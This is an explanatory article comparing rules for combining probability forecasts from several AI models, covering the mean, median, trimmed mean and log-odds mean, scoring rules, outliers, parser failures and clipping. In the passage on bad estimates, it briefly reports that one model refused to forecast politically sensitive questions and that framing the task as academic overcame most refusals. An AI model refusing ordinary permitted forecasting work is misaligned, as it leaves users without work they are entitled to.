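# Combining probability estimates from several AI models: median and trimmed mean compared with plain averaging

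## What is being combined and how the result is scored

Forecast aggregation means combining several probabilities for the same event into one. Economists, epidemiologists and energy companies have long combined forecasts of many kinds. Researchers now do the same with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can be prompted to give the probability of a future event as a number between 0 and 1. The obvious method is to average the probabilities. The median and the trimmed mean limit the influence of any probability far from the rest. Whether this helps depends on the errors the models make and on how the forecasts are scored.

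### Five estimates of one event

Suppose five models estimate the probability that a central bank will cut its interest rate at its next meeting, and their estimates are 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.97. The five estimates together are a pool, and a combination rule is a formula that turns the pool into one probability. We can observe only whether the bank cuts the rate, not the "true" probability, so one event provides little evidence about which rule is better.

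The five estimates may come from five different models or from five runs of one model. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines a forecaster as a model version together with its prompt and the information it receives, so one model under two prompts counts as two forecasters. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why runs of the same forecaster still differ. The sampling temperature setting makes the model pick its next word partly at random, the search step may bring back different articles, and the computation has small numerical differences that operators generally cannot switch off.

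Estimates from repeated runs of the same system can differ widely. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran one search-equipped system five times on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. All five runs started at 0.5 and then followed different searches. At its last step, one run took into account that the site relied on static map images that someone would have to edit by hand, and its estimate fell from 0.65 to 0.28. The mean of the five estimates was 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the answer was no. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025), by Rohan Alur and colleagues, found that using one run per question gave highly variable scores even when averaged over 1,610 questions.

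### The combination rules

Write the estimates as p₁, …, pₙ, and the same numbers sorted from lowest to highest as x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ.

The **mean**, also known as the linear opinion pool, is

m = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

which for the five models is 3.82 / 5 = 0.764.

The **median** is the middle value of the sorted estimates, here 0.80. If n is even, it is the average of the two middle values.

The **trimmed mean** drops the k lowest and the k highest estimates and averages what remains:

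(xₖ₊₁ + … + xₙ₋ₖ) / (n − 2k)

Dropping the highest and lowest of the five models' estimates gives a trimmed mean of (0.70 + 0.80 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.783. Statisticians often state the trim as the percentage dropped from each end, so a 10% trimmed mean of ten estimates drops the highest and the lowest.

The **Winsorized mean** replaces the k lowest estimates with xₖ₊₁ and the k highest with xₙ₋ₖ, then averages all n values. For k = 1, the pool becomes 0.70, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.85, and its average is 0.78.

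The **log-odds mean** works on another scale. It converts each probability to its log-odds, averages those, and converts back:

L = average of ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)), result = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Here L is 1.489 and the result is 0.816. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which compares rules on a pool of fifteen models, describes an equivalent method, which takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for yes and that of the probabilities for no, then rescales the two means so that they sum to one. It also likens the rule to extremizing, which means pushing a combined probability away from one half. The log-odds mean is usually further from one half than the plain mean, but not always. For 0.20, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75, the log-odds mean is 0.558 and the plain mean is 0.560. A single estimate of exactly 0 makes the result 0, unless another estimate is exactly 1, in which case there is no result.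 Systems therefore tend to clip their estimates; Murphy's keeps each submitted estimate between 0.02 and 0.98.

Several of these rules give the same result when there are few estimates. With two, the median equals the mean, and trimming one from each side would leave nothing. With three, trimming one from each side leaves the median, and Winsorizing also gives the median. With four, trimming one from each side leaves the two middle estimates, whose average is the median. A trimmed mean can differ from the median only when there are five or more estimates. The main experiments of Peng and colleagues use pairs of models, so they cannot compare the median with the mean. The log-odds mean can differ from the plain mean even with two estimates. For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to odds of 1 and 9. The geometric mean of those odds is 3, which gives a probability of 0.75, while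 the plain mean is 0.70.

Methods for combining estimates vary. Murphy averages five runs by default, while *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses the median of five in one evaluation. Peng and colleagues report that Schoenegger and colleagues took the median of twelve models' estimates in 2024, and that the team behind ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting by AI models, tried both the median and geometric means.

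### The scores

The **Brier score** is the average, over events, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A probability of 0.7 for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the original formula for weather forecasts. It sums over both classes, rain and no rain, so its scores run from 0 to 2, twice the modern values. Some papers convert the score to a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which higher is better and always answering 0.5 scores 50.

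Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not play. If an event has chance q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules.

| Rule | Result for the five models | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no |
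|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.764 | 0.056 | 0.584 |
| Trimmed mean, one per side | 0.783 | 0.047 | 0.614 |
| Winsorized mean, one per side | 0.780 | 0.048 | 0.608 |
| Median | 0.800 | 0.040 | 0.640 |
| Log-odds mean | 0.816 | 0.034 | 0.666 |

On one event the ranking is simply the order of the probabilities, reversed when the outcome flips. A real comparison needs many events.

The **log score** is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, again averaged over events. A probability of 0.7 for an event that happens scores 0.357. The two scores differ most for confident mistakes. A probability of 0.01 for an event that happens gives a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a log score of 4.6, which has no maximum. For that reason, Aitchison and colleagues clip every combined probability to between 0.05 and 0.95. They report the log score in a rescaled form from the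 forecasting site Metaculus, in which 50% scores 0 points, perfect foresight scores 100, and higher is better.

**Calibration** differs from accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as forecast, so that about 70% of the events given 0.7 happen. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain followed only half of the forecasts of 0.80 or more. The usual summary of calibration is the **expected calibration error**. To compute it, Peng and colleagues sort the forecasts into ten bins of equal width, find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. If 36 of 60 events given 0.7 happen, and 8 of 40 events given 0.2 happen, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

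A forecaster can easily achieve a low calibration error without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If 30% of events happen, answering 0.3 every time gives a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.21. A combination rule can therefore improve calibration while worsening the Brier score, or the reverse, so a comparison should report both.

### Why averaging helps

The Brier score is a convex function of the stated probability, so its curve lies below the straight line between any two of its points. For any convex function, the value at an average is at most the average of the values. The mean of a pool of forecasts therefore never has a worse Brier score than the forecasts have on average, whether or not the event happens.

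Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out the exact size of the gain, for neural networks trained to approximate a function. The derivation takes three lines. Split each member's error into its distance from the mean and the mean's own error:

pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Square both sides and average over the pool. The cross term is 2(m − y) times the average of (pᵢ − m), and that average is zero by the definition of the mean. What remains, rearranged, is

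(m − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − m)²

The mean's score equals the members' average score minus the spread, which is the variance of the pool around the mean. In the interest-rate example, the spread is 0.0250. If the bank cuts, the members score 0.0807 on average and the mean scores 0.0557. If the bank does not cut, the members average 0.6087 and the mean scores 0.5837. The gain is 0.0250 in both cases because the spread does not depend on the outcome, so anyone can compute it before the event.

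Krogh and Vedelsby drew two conclusions. A million identical networks are no more accurate than one, because their spread is zero. And since the combined prediction's error cannot be negative, the members' average error is at least as large as their spread. Wide disagreement therefore shows that the members are inaccurate on average, but close agreement doesn't show that they are accurate, since they may all be wrong in the same way.

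The mean forecast is compared with the average member, so the best member may still beat it. In Murphy's WorldAtlas case, the five runs had an average Brier score of about 0.36 and the mean of their forecasts scored 0.32, but the sceptical run scored 0.08. Averaging is useful because nobody knew beforehand which run would score best.

The mean has the same guarantee under the log score, since −ln p is also convex, but the gain then depends on the outcome: 0.024 if the bank cuts and 0.338 if it does not. The log-odds mean also has a guarantee under the log score, with a gain of 0.090 either way in this example, but it has none under the Brier score. For example, if two models give estimates of 0.01 and 0.5 for an event that happens, their Brier scores average 0.615, while the log-odds mean of their estimates is 0.091, which has a worse score of 0.826.

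There is no guarantee for the median under either score. Suppose three models give 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.81, 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.543. The mean estimate is 0.367 and scores 0.401. The median is 0.1 and scores 0.81, much worse than the 0.543 expected from picking one of the three models at random. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest estimates is also 0.1, so it gets the same score as the median.

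The median's score can be at most twice as bad as the average score of its members. If the event happens, at least half of the estimates are at or below the median, and each of those scores no better than the median does. The members' average score is therefore at least half the median's. If the event does not happen, the same argument applies to the estimates at or above the median.

The median may still have been a reasonable choice in this example. Had the event not happened, the median would have scored 0.01, better than the mean's 0.134. By the formula for the expected score, the estimate closer to the true chance does better in the long run. For this pool, the median is therefore the better rule if the true chance is below 0.233, the midpoint between 0.1 and 0.367, and the mean is better if it is above. The choice depends on whether the model that gave 0.9 made a mistake or was the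 only one to find the relevant fact, as the sceptical run did in the WorldAtlas case.

The mean is the default that any other rule has to beat. It needs no tuning and never scores worse than its members do on average, though it reacts to every outlier and tends to be underconfident. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than fifty years of research, most of it on forecasts of quantities, and found simple combinations hard to beat. Equal weights often do better than weights chosen by theory, which forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle.

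### Where the rules come from

Trimming is older than the theory behind the mean. In 1755, Roger Boscovich and Christopher Maire were testing whether the Earth bulges at the equator. They had five measurements of a degree of latitude, and each of the ten possible pairs gave an estimate of a slope. One estimate was negative, which made no physical sense. According to the statistician Stephen Portnoy in *The shock of the mean* (*Significance*, 2018), they saw that dropping only that one would bias the result, so they dropped the highest and lowest and averaged the other eight.

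Laplace later showed that the median is the number with the smallest total absolute distance to the observations. The mean has the smallest total squared distance, and Legendre and Gauss built least squares on that criterion. Gauss conceded in 1823 that one could settle the choice between absolute and squared errors "only by an arbitrary decision". Portnoy attributes the mean's later dominance more to convenience and Gauss's reputation than to any proof that it was the better estimator.

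In 1907, Francis Galton argued for the median using 787 guesses at the dressed weight of an ox. He reasoned that if each guess counted as one vote, a majority would reject any guess but the middle one as too high or too low. He reported a median of 1,207 pounds and a true weight of 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the original worksheets and corrected the median to 1,208 and the weight to 1,197. The mean of the guesses, which Galton gave only after a reader, Hooker, asked about it, was also 1,197. In this one case, trimming would have moved the answer towards the median and made it worse.

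In 1961, the statistician Mervyn Stone described the opinion pool, a weighted average of the probability distributions of group members who want the same thing but disagree about the odds. With equal weights, it is the mean. Stone's is the earliest work on aggregation that Peng and colleagues cite. In 1969, Bates and Granger described a way to choose the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error.

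Robust statistics, the study of methods that work even when some of the data are bad, took shape in the same decade. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, traces much of it to a 1960 paper by John Tukey and describes the median as in some sense the most robust estimator, since it tolerates totally wrong values in up to half of the sample. Hampel was thinking of measurements, where a misplaced decimal point can throw a value off by any amount. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far one bad estimate can move the mean and so weakens the case for the median.

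## How one outlying estimate moves the average

Suppose five models estimate the probability that a government will default on its debt this year. Four give 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04, and the fifth gives 0.60. The mean is 0.144, more than three times the highest of the four low estimates. The median is 0.03, the trimmed mean after dropping the lowest and highest estimates is 0.033, and the log-odds mean is 0.062.

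### How far the mean can move

If one model in a pool of n changes its estimate from a to b, the mean changes by (b − a)/n. Because estimates lie between 0 and 1, one model can move the mean by at most 1/n, which is 0.2 in a pool of five. In the example, the four low estimates average 0.03. If the fifth model had also given 0.03, the mean would have been 0.03, so its estimate of 0.60 raised the mean by (0.60 − 0.03)/5 = 0.114. Whatever the fifth model gives, the mean stays between 0.024 and 0.224.

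Galton complained that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", a remark his biographer quotes in *Statistical Investigations*. The formula (b − a)/n expresses this proportion. Its value is limited for probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, but not for quantities such as a number of days. The system in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) samples five forecasts of how a merger will end and how many days it will take, and takes the median of each to limit the effect of outliers. Suppose four samples give 90, 95, 100 and 105 days, and the software misreads the year 2027 in the fifth reply as a number of days. The mean becomes 483 days, whereas changing one of the five probabilities could move their average by at most 0.2.

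A shift of 0.114 matters little for an event with a probability of about one half, but it can be several times the probability of a rare event. If the true probability of default is 0.03, the mean is 4.8 times the true value, and a lender who uses it to charge for expected losses would charge almost five times as much as it should.

The median is 0.03 whether the fifth model gives 0 or 1, but only because the other four agree. If they had given 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, changing the fifth estimate from 0 to 1 would move the median from 0.05 to 0.95, and the mean only from 0.40 to 0.60. When the estimates fall into two widely separated groups, one estimate can therefore move the median much more than the mean.

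### What the shift costs

If the true probability q is 0.03, a forecast of exactly q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q) = 0.0291. Using the mean as the forecast increases the expected score by the mean's squared distance from q, which is 0.114² = 0.0130.

| Rule | Result | Expected Brier score, true probability 0.03 | Expected log score, true probability 0.03 | Expected Brier score, true probability 0.60 |
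|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.144 | 0.0421 | 0.209 | 0.448 |
| Log-odds mean | 0.062 | 0.0301 | 0.145 | 0.530 |
| Trimmed mean, one per side | 0.033 | 0.0291 | 0.135 | 0.561 |
| Median | 0.030 | 0.0291 | 0.135 | 0.565 |

When the outlier is wrong, the mean's expected Brier score is 45% worse than the median's, and its expected log score is 55% worse. The log-odds mean avoids most of this loss. But the loss is small in absolute terms. If one question in a hundred has an outlier like this, the mean's average Brier score over all hundred questions worsens by only 0.00013.

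The loss is also hard to detect. When the event does not happen, the mean scores 0.0207 and the median 0.0009. When it does happen, the mean scores 0.733 and the median 0.941, so the mean's advantage in one default outweighs the median's advantage in ten years without one. A test of ten such questions has a 26% chance of including at least one default, which is enough to put the mean ahead even though the median is the better rule on every question.

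### When the outlier is right

So far the fifth model has been wrong by assumption. Now let r be the chance that it is right and the true probability is 0.60. Otherwise the true probability is 0.03. Overall, the chance of default is

q = 0.03 + 0.57r

Under the Brier score, the mean beats the median once q exceeds the midpoint between them, (0.03 + 0.144)/2 = 0.087, which happens when r exceeds 0.10. Such a small chance is enough because, as the last column of the table shows, using the median instead of the mean improves the score by 0.013 if the outlier is wrong but worsens it by 0.117, nine times as much, if the outlier is right.

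The break-even is the same however far away the outlier is. If n − 1 models agree on a and one gives b, the median is a, the mean is a + (b − a)/n, and the midpoint between them is a + (b − a)/(2n). The break-even is therefore always 1/(2n), which is 17% in a pool of three, 10% in a pool of five and 5% in a pool of ten. The mean is exactly the right forecast when r = 1/n, which is the outlier's chance of being right if each model is equally likely to be the one that is right.

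Under the log score, the mean starts to beat the median at a lower r, about 8%, because the log score penalizes a low forecast more heavily when the event happens. The log-odds mean lies between the mean and the median, and it has the best expected Brier score of the four rules when r is between about 3% and 13%. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the outlier is a mistake or reflects something the other models missed might reasonably prefer the log-odds mean for a pool like this.

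Four models that agree do not make r negligible, since all four may rest on the same argument, for example that this country has never defaulted. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that a probability taken from an argument holds only if the argument is sound. The full probability of an event X is

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

If the probability is 0.03 when the argument is sound and 0.60 when it is flawed, and there is a 10% chance of a flaw, the formula gives 0.087, which is again the break-even value. The effect is much stronger for very small probabilities. The paper considers an argument that looks very solid but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the event has a 1% probability when the argument is flawed, the possibility of a flaw alone adds one in 100,000 to the overall probability, however much smaller the argument's own figure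 is.

In the WorldAtlas case, dropping the one run with a low estimate and averaging the other four would have given about 0.64 and worsened the Brier score from 0.32 to 0.41.

### Where bad estimates come from

The fifth model's estimate may reflect something the other models missed, or it may be an error. Language models reply in text, and software called a parser has to find the probability in it. This step often fails. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* put 208 questions to fifteen models and asked for a tagged number at the end of each reply. At first, Gemini Flash gave no readable probability on 88% of the questions and Gemini Pro gave none on 66%. Mistral 7B left out the tag on 46%, and Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer 22.6%, all of them politically sensitive. Together, these four models failed to give more than two of the fifteen answers on an average question. One follow-up message recovered most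 of the Gemini answers, and a note describing the task as an academic exercise overcame most of the refusals. In the end, 12 of the 3,120 answers, or 0.4%, were missing.

A misread number is worse than a missing one because it looks like an ordinary estimate. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked four models whether cancer trials would run to completion, and collected the answers twice. In the first collection, the parser took the first number in short replies and the last number in long ones, so it misread some replies that began with a trial code or a number in bold. The software kept only the first 80 characters of each reply. For the second collection, the study required a fixed answer line and stored every reply in full. A few misread answers can ruin individual forecasts without noticeably changing a summary score. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the trials almost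 equally well in both collections, scoring 0.921 and 0.923 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A parser can also misread percentages. A model that should give a number between 0 and 1 may write "0.6%", and a parser that ignores the percent sign reads this as 0.6, a hundred times too high. The 0.60 in the example could have arisen this way, in which case the fifth model's estimate was 0.006, the lowest in the pool, and the correct mean is 0.025. The opposite error occurs when the prompt asks for a percentage and a model writes 0.6 for 60%. The parser in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) rejects numbers outside the permitted range before it converts them to percentages. This kind of check catches a 60 on a scale from 0 to 1, but not a 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 100.

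A model may also answer the reverse of the question. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a case with Gemini Pro 1.5, now an old model. It was asked ten times whether one place was south of another. Seven of its answers were wrong, although the reasoning was correct until the final yes or no. If the fifth model in the example had estimated 0.03 but reported the reverse, 0.97, the mean would rise to 0.218 and the log-odds mean to 0.108.

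One way to check a model's estimate is to also ask for the probability that the event will not happen, since the two answers should sum to one. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied this test to GPT-5.1 with web search. The squared error was 0.047 for single runs and 0.011 for the mean of ten runs. If the errors were independent, averaging ten runs would have cut the squared error to a tenth, or about 0.005, so some of the inconsistency recurs from run to run and averaging cannot remove it.

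No combination rule can distinguish a misread answer from a real disagreement. Trimming drops the most extreme estimates whatever their cause. *LEAP* (2026), a method for forecasting with likelihoods elicited from a language model, instead compares estimates of a quantity with a starting forecast based on data from outside the pool. It discards any estimate more than four standard deviations from that forecast, on the assumption that the model has confused the units, recalled an old value or mixed up two assets. Without such data, it has no trusted reference and does not apply the rule.

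The most direct remedy is to read the reply that produced the outlier. It is better to set the rules for parsing replies without looking at the estimates, because an analyst who sees them might unintentionally choose the rule that removes unwelcome answers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) revised its parser after finding replies that had an extra probability in a heading or listed the same estimates twice, but nobody looked at the probability values while making the change.

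### Failed runs recorded as one half

When a run crashes or returns nothing readable, some systems record 0.5, which is an outlier in a pool of confident estimates. Murphy gives the example of four runs near 0.95 and one failed run. The mean falls nine points to (4 × 0.95 + 0.5)/5 = 0.86, while the median stays near 0.95. On the log-odds scale, 0.95 is 2.94 and 0.5 is 0, so the average is 2.36, or a probability of 0.913, a loss of about four points. Murphy considers this smaller loss one practical reason log-odds averaging did well in his tests.

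That advantage disappears once most of the runs fail:

| Failed runs out of five | Mean | Log-odds mean | Trimmed mean, one per side | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

With three failures the median is the worst of the four rules, since it ignores the two runs that worked.

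Failure rates vary widely between models. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark that replays past news to AI forecasters, scheduled 3,188 forecasts per model in each of several conditions. With search tools but no memory of earlier forecasts, Claude Opus 4.8 never failed, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 4.5% of forecasts and gpt-oss-120b failed on 19.5%. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b never failed. If each run in a pool of five has an independent 19.5% chance of failing, 66% of pools contain at least one failed run and about 5% contain three or more. A search outage would affect all five runs at once, making the case in the last row of the table more common.

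*Forecast-Dojo* scores an unreadable yes/no answer as 0.5. That is reasonable in a benchmark, where leaving out failures would inflate the score of a model that fails mostly on hard questions. But when estimates are combined, the 0.5 is treated as if a model had judged the evidence to be evenly balanced. Scoring failures this way can also distort comparisons between systems. Murphy had earlier found large gains for the model Kimi K2.5 when it kept a running summary of its beliefs. But it submitted answers to only 6.2% of market questions without the summary, against 82.4% with it, and the failed runs counted as 0.5. He left these results out because they mixed forecasting skill with recovery from failures.

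It is usually better to retry and, if that fails too, treat the answer as missing. *Hearsay or Fact?* retries once and records a second failure as missing, and *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* computes the mean and the median from whatever answers remain. In Murphy's example, treating the failed answer as missing gives 0.95 under every rule. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), which studies groups of models that see one another's estimates, instead repeats a model's previous estimate after persistent failures. This avoids creating an outlier but makes the model's estimates look more stable than they are. Gaps can also be too large to fill. In the same study, 23 of the 135 original judging trials produced nothing usable.

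### Probability or log-odds

Which estimate is the outlier can depend on the scale. If a typical estimate is 0.03, then on the probability scale an estimate of 0.60 is 0.57 away and an estimate of 0.0001 is only about 0.03 away. On the log-odds scale, 0.60 is 3.9 away and 0.0001 is 5.7 away, so the lower estimate is more extreme.

If the fifth model gives 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the mean falls only from 0.0242 to 0.0240, but the log-odds mean falls from 0.015 to 0.0095. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this sensitivity as an advantage, because an expert who gives a very low probability may have strong evidence. That is a good reason to use the log-odds mean if the fifth model has found a law that rules out a default this year. But if its estimate is just carelessly low, that one answer cuts the combined forecast to less than a third of what the other four models gave.

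*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the power of a single 0 over the log-odds mean as a veto, and treats the plain mean's lack of a veto as a disadvantage. A veto may suit a group whose members should each be able to block an outcome, but it is dangerous in forecasting, partly because a 0 may only be a small probability rounded down. The cancer-trial study asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, so a model that put the chance at 0.3% could only answer 0.

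Log-odds averaging also has theoretical support. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) reports a result by Neyman and Roughgarden that each proper scoring rule has a matching way of combining forecasts. The log-odds mean matches the log score, and the plain mean matches the Brier score. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets log-odds averaging as averaging the experts' evidence, because by Bayes' rule a new piece of evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds.

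Suppose a rating agency downgrades the country in our example, and such downgrades are ten times as common before a default as otherwise. The news multiplies the odds of default by ten. If we update each model's forecast and then average the results, the mean is 0.375. If we average first and then update, it is 0.627. The log-odds mean is 0.396 in either order, and the median is 0.236 in either order. The two means differ because the outlier accounts for most of the initial average of 0.144. If we think of the mean as giving each model an equal chance of being right, the downgrade is also evidence that the fifth model is right, and averaging before updating includes that evidence in the result.

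The median of an odd number of estimates is the same on both scales, because converting to log-odds preserves their order. With an even number, the two medians can differ, because each is the average of the two middle estimates. For 0.02, 0.03, 0.60 and 0.65, the median is 0.315 when the middle estimates are averaged as probabilities, and 0.177 when they are averaged as log-odds and converted back. The scale makes little difference to the trimmed mean in the five-model example, because the three remaining estimates are close together. Their average is 0.0333 using probabilities and 0.0330 using log-odds.

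### Clipping

Clipping every estimate to a floor and a ceiling removes the veto and limits the influence of any one model on the log-odds mean. If the floor is ε and the ceiling 1 − ε, one model can multiply the combined odds by at most

((1 − ε)/ε)^(2/n)

For five models, this factor is 4.7 with a floor of 0.02 and 8.3 with a floor of 0.005. If the fifth model in the example gives 0, the log-odds mean is 0.027 with a floor of 0.02, 0.021 with a floor of 0.005, and 0.0095 with a floor of 0.0001. Because the floor affects the result, a report of a log-odds mean should state which floor was used.

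This matters most for models that often give extreme answers. In the cancer-trial study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. Over six runs on 150 of the trials, its answers jumped between 0 and 100 on 21% of those 150. Suppose four runs of such a model give 1 and a fifth gives 0. The mean is 0.80. The log-odds mean is 0.91 with a floor of 0.02, 0.96 with a floor of 0.005 and 0.996 with a floor of 0.0001, so it depends largely on the choice of floor. The unclipped median is 1, and its log score is infinite if the event does not happen.

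Clipping each estimate before combining them keeps a stray zero from overriding the other models' estimates in the log-odds mean. Clipping only the combined forecast doesn't prevent this. Murphy narrows the clipping range to 0.05–0.95 for runs that time out before submitting an answer.

Clipping discards information from well-founded extreme forecasts. If five models all correctly give 0.001, a floor of 0.02 raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0004 but triples the expected log score, from 0.008 to 0.024. A floor that is harmless for questions about next month's politics can be far too high for questions about rare disasters.

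## How the median and the trimmed mean behave when errors have heavy tails

Over many events, the best combination rule depends on how often large errors occur and how large they are. Errors have heavy tails when extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. About one normal error in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the centre, and about one in 1.7 million lies more than five. For the Laplace distribution, the figures are about one in 70 and one in 1,200. The Cauchy distribution has tails so heavy that its variance is undefined, and the average of a thousand Cauchy errors is as spread out as a single one.

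### What a heavy tail means for a probability

Probability estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the mean of n independent estimates has a variance of at most 0.25/n. Their errors therefore cannot behave like Cauchy errors. For probabilities, "heavy tails" can only mean occasional gross errors among estimates that otherwise lie close together, or heavy tails on the log-odds scale.

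Hampel concluded that it was normal for 5–10% of the values in a data set to be wrong. He had collected figures from several fields: about 10% "wild shots" in engineering data, 8–12% gross errors in a spot check of a clinic's records, and 5% certain and 2% suspected errors in seismogram readings. If each estimate has an independent 10% chance of being a gross error, 41% of pools of five estimates contain at least one, but only 0.9% contain three or more.

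Even carefully collected data have somewhat heavy tails. Hampel cites Harold Jeffreys's analysis of nine long series of observations, whose errors resembled t-distributions with five to nine degrees of freedom. These distributions look much like the normal curve, but with such errors the mean uses only 80% to 93% of the information in the data, while its user believes it uses all of it.

An upward error of 3 units on the log-odds scale turns a probability of 0.50 into 0.95. For a rare event, the effect depends on the direction of the error. The same size of error turns 0.03 into 0.38 if upward and 0.0015 if downward. The variances below apply to the scale on which the estimates are averaged, so they describe the log-odds mean if the errors have the stated shape in log-odds.

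### Influence and breakdown

The influence function measures how a combination rule responds to a small share of estimates at some value x. Add a share ε of such estimates to a very large pool, divide the change in the result by ε, and let ε shrink to zero. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) treats it as the first derivative of a rule. For a symmetric distribution of estimates with centre μ and density f, the three influence functions are:

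- mean: x − μ
- median: 1/(2f(μ)) if x is above the centre, and minus that if x is below
- trimmed mean with a share α dropped from each end: (x − μ)/(1 − 2α) inside the range that the rule keeps, and constant beyond its edges

The mean's influence grows with distance, while the other two level off. A small pool shows the same pattern. Suppose four models give 0.20, 0.26, 0.32 and 0.40, and the fifth estimate varies:

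| Fifth estimate | Mean | Trimmed mean, one per side | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| 0.29 | 0.294 | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| 0.40 | 0.316 | 0.327 | 0.320 |
| 1 | 0.436 | 0.327 | 0.320 |

An estimate that the trimmed mean drops still affects the result. When the fifth estimate moves from 0 to 1, the trimmed mean rises from 0.260 to 0.327 because it now drops 0.20 instead of 0.40. The median and trimmed mean are more sensitive than the plain mean to changes in an estimate near the centre. When the fifth estimate moves between 0.26 and 0.32, the median changes by the same amount, the trimmed mean by a third as much, and the mean by a fifth as much. The median jumps when a pool splits into two camps because there are few estimates near the centre, so f(μ) is small and the influence factor 1/(2f(μ)) is large.

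The breakdown point measures what share of bad estimates a combining rule can tolerate. *Robust estimators*, a textbook chapter, defines it as the largest share of a sample that can change without the result moving arbitrarily far. It is 0 for the mean, about α for a trimmed mean that drops a share α of the estimates from each end, and close to one half for the median. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no combined estimate can move arbitrarily far, and by this definition even the mean would never break down.

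One useful measure of robustness for probabilities is the number of bad estimates a rule can take while its result is certain to stay within the range of the sound ones. This number is zero for the mean and the log-odds mean. It is k for a trimmed mean that drops k estimates from each side, because with at most k bad estimates, everything left after trimming lies between the lowest and highest sound estimates. For the median, it is the largest whole number below n/2, where n is the size of the pool, so it is 1 for a pool of three, 2 for five, 4 for ten and 7 for fifteen. The guarantee is weak if the sound estimates run from 0.05 to 0.95, because the result could then be almost any probability.

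Errors can shift a rule's result even when there are too few of them to break it down, and the breakdown point doesn't measure that shift. Suppose 10% of a very large pool consists of errors above all the sound estimates, which follow a normal distribution. The median of the whole pool is then the 55.6th percentile of the sound estimates, which is 0.14 of their standard deviations too high. A trimmed mean that drops 20% from each end is 0.16 standard deviations too high, and one that drops 10% from each end is 0.21 too high. Loh's lecture course *Robust statistics* (2023) presents the general result that the median has the smallest possible worst-case bias under this kind of contamination. This is the best theoretical argument for the median over the trimmed mean, and it applies when gross errors tend to fall on one side.

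### How much precision each rule loses or gains

When errors fall evenly on both sides, all three rules are right on average and the comparison comes down to variance. In a large pool of independent estimates, the variance of a rule is the average of its squared influence, divided by n. For the mean this gives σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single estimate. For the median it gives

1 / (4n f(μ)²)

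A normal distribution with σ = 1 has a density of 1/√(2π) at its centre, so the median's variance is (π/2)/n, or about 1.57/n, compared with 1/n for the mean. The median of 157 estimates is therefore about as precise as the mean of 100. A Laplace distribution with scale b has a variance of 2b² and a central density of 1/(2b), so the median's variance is b²/n, half the mean's 2b²/n.

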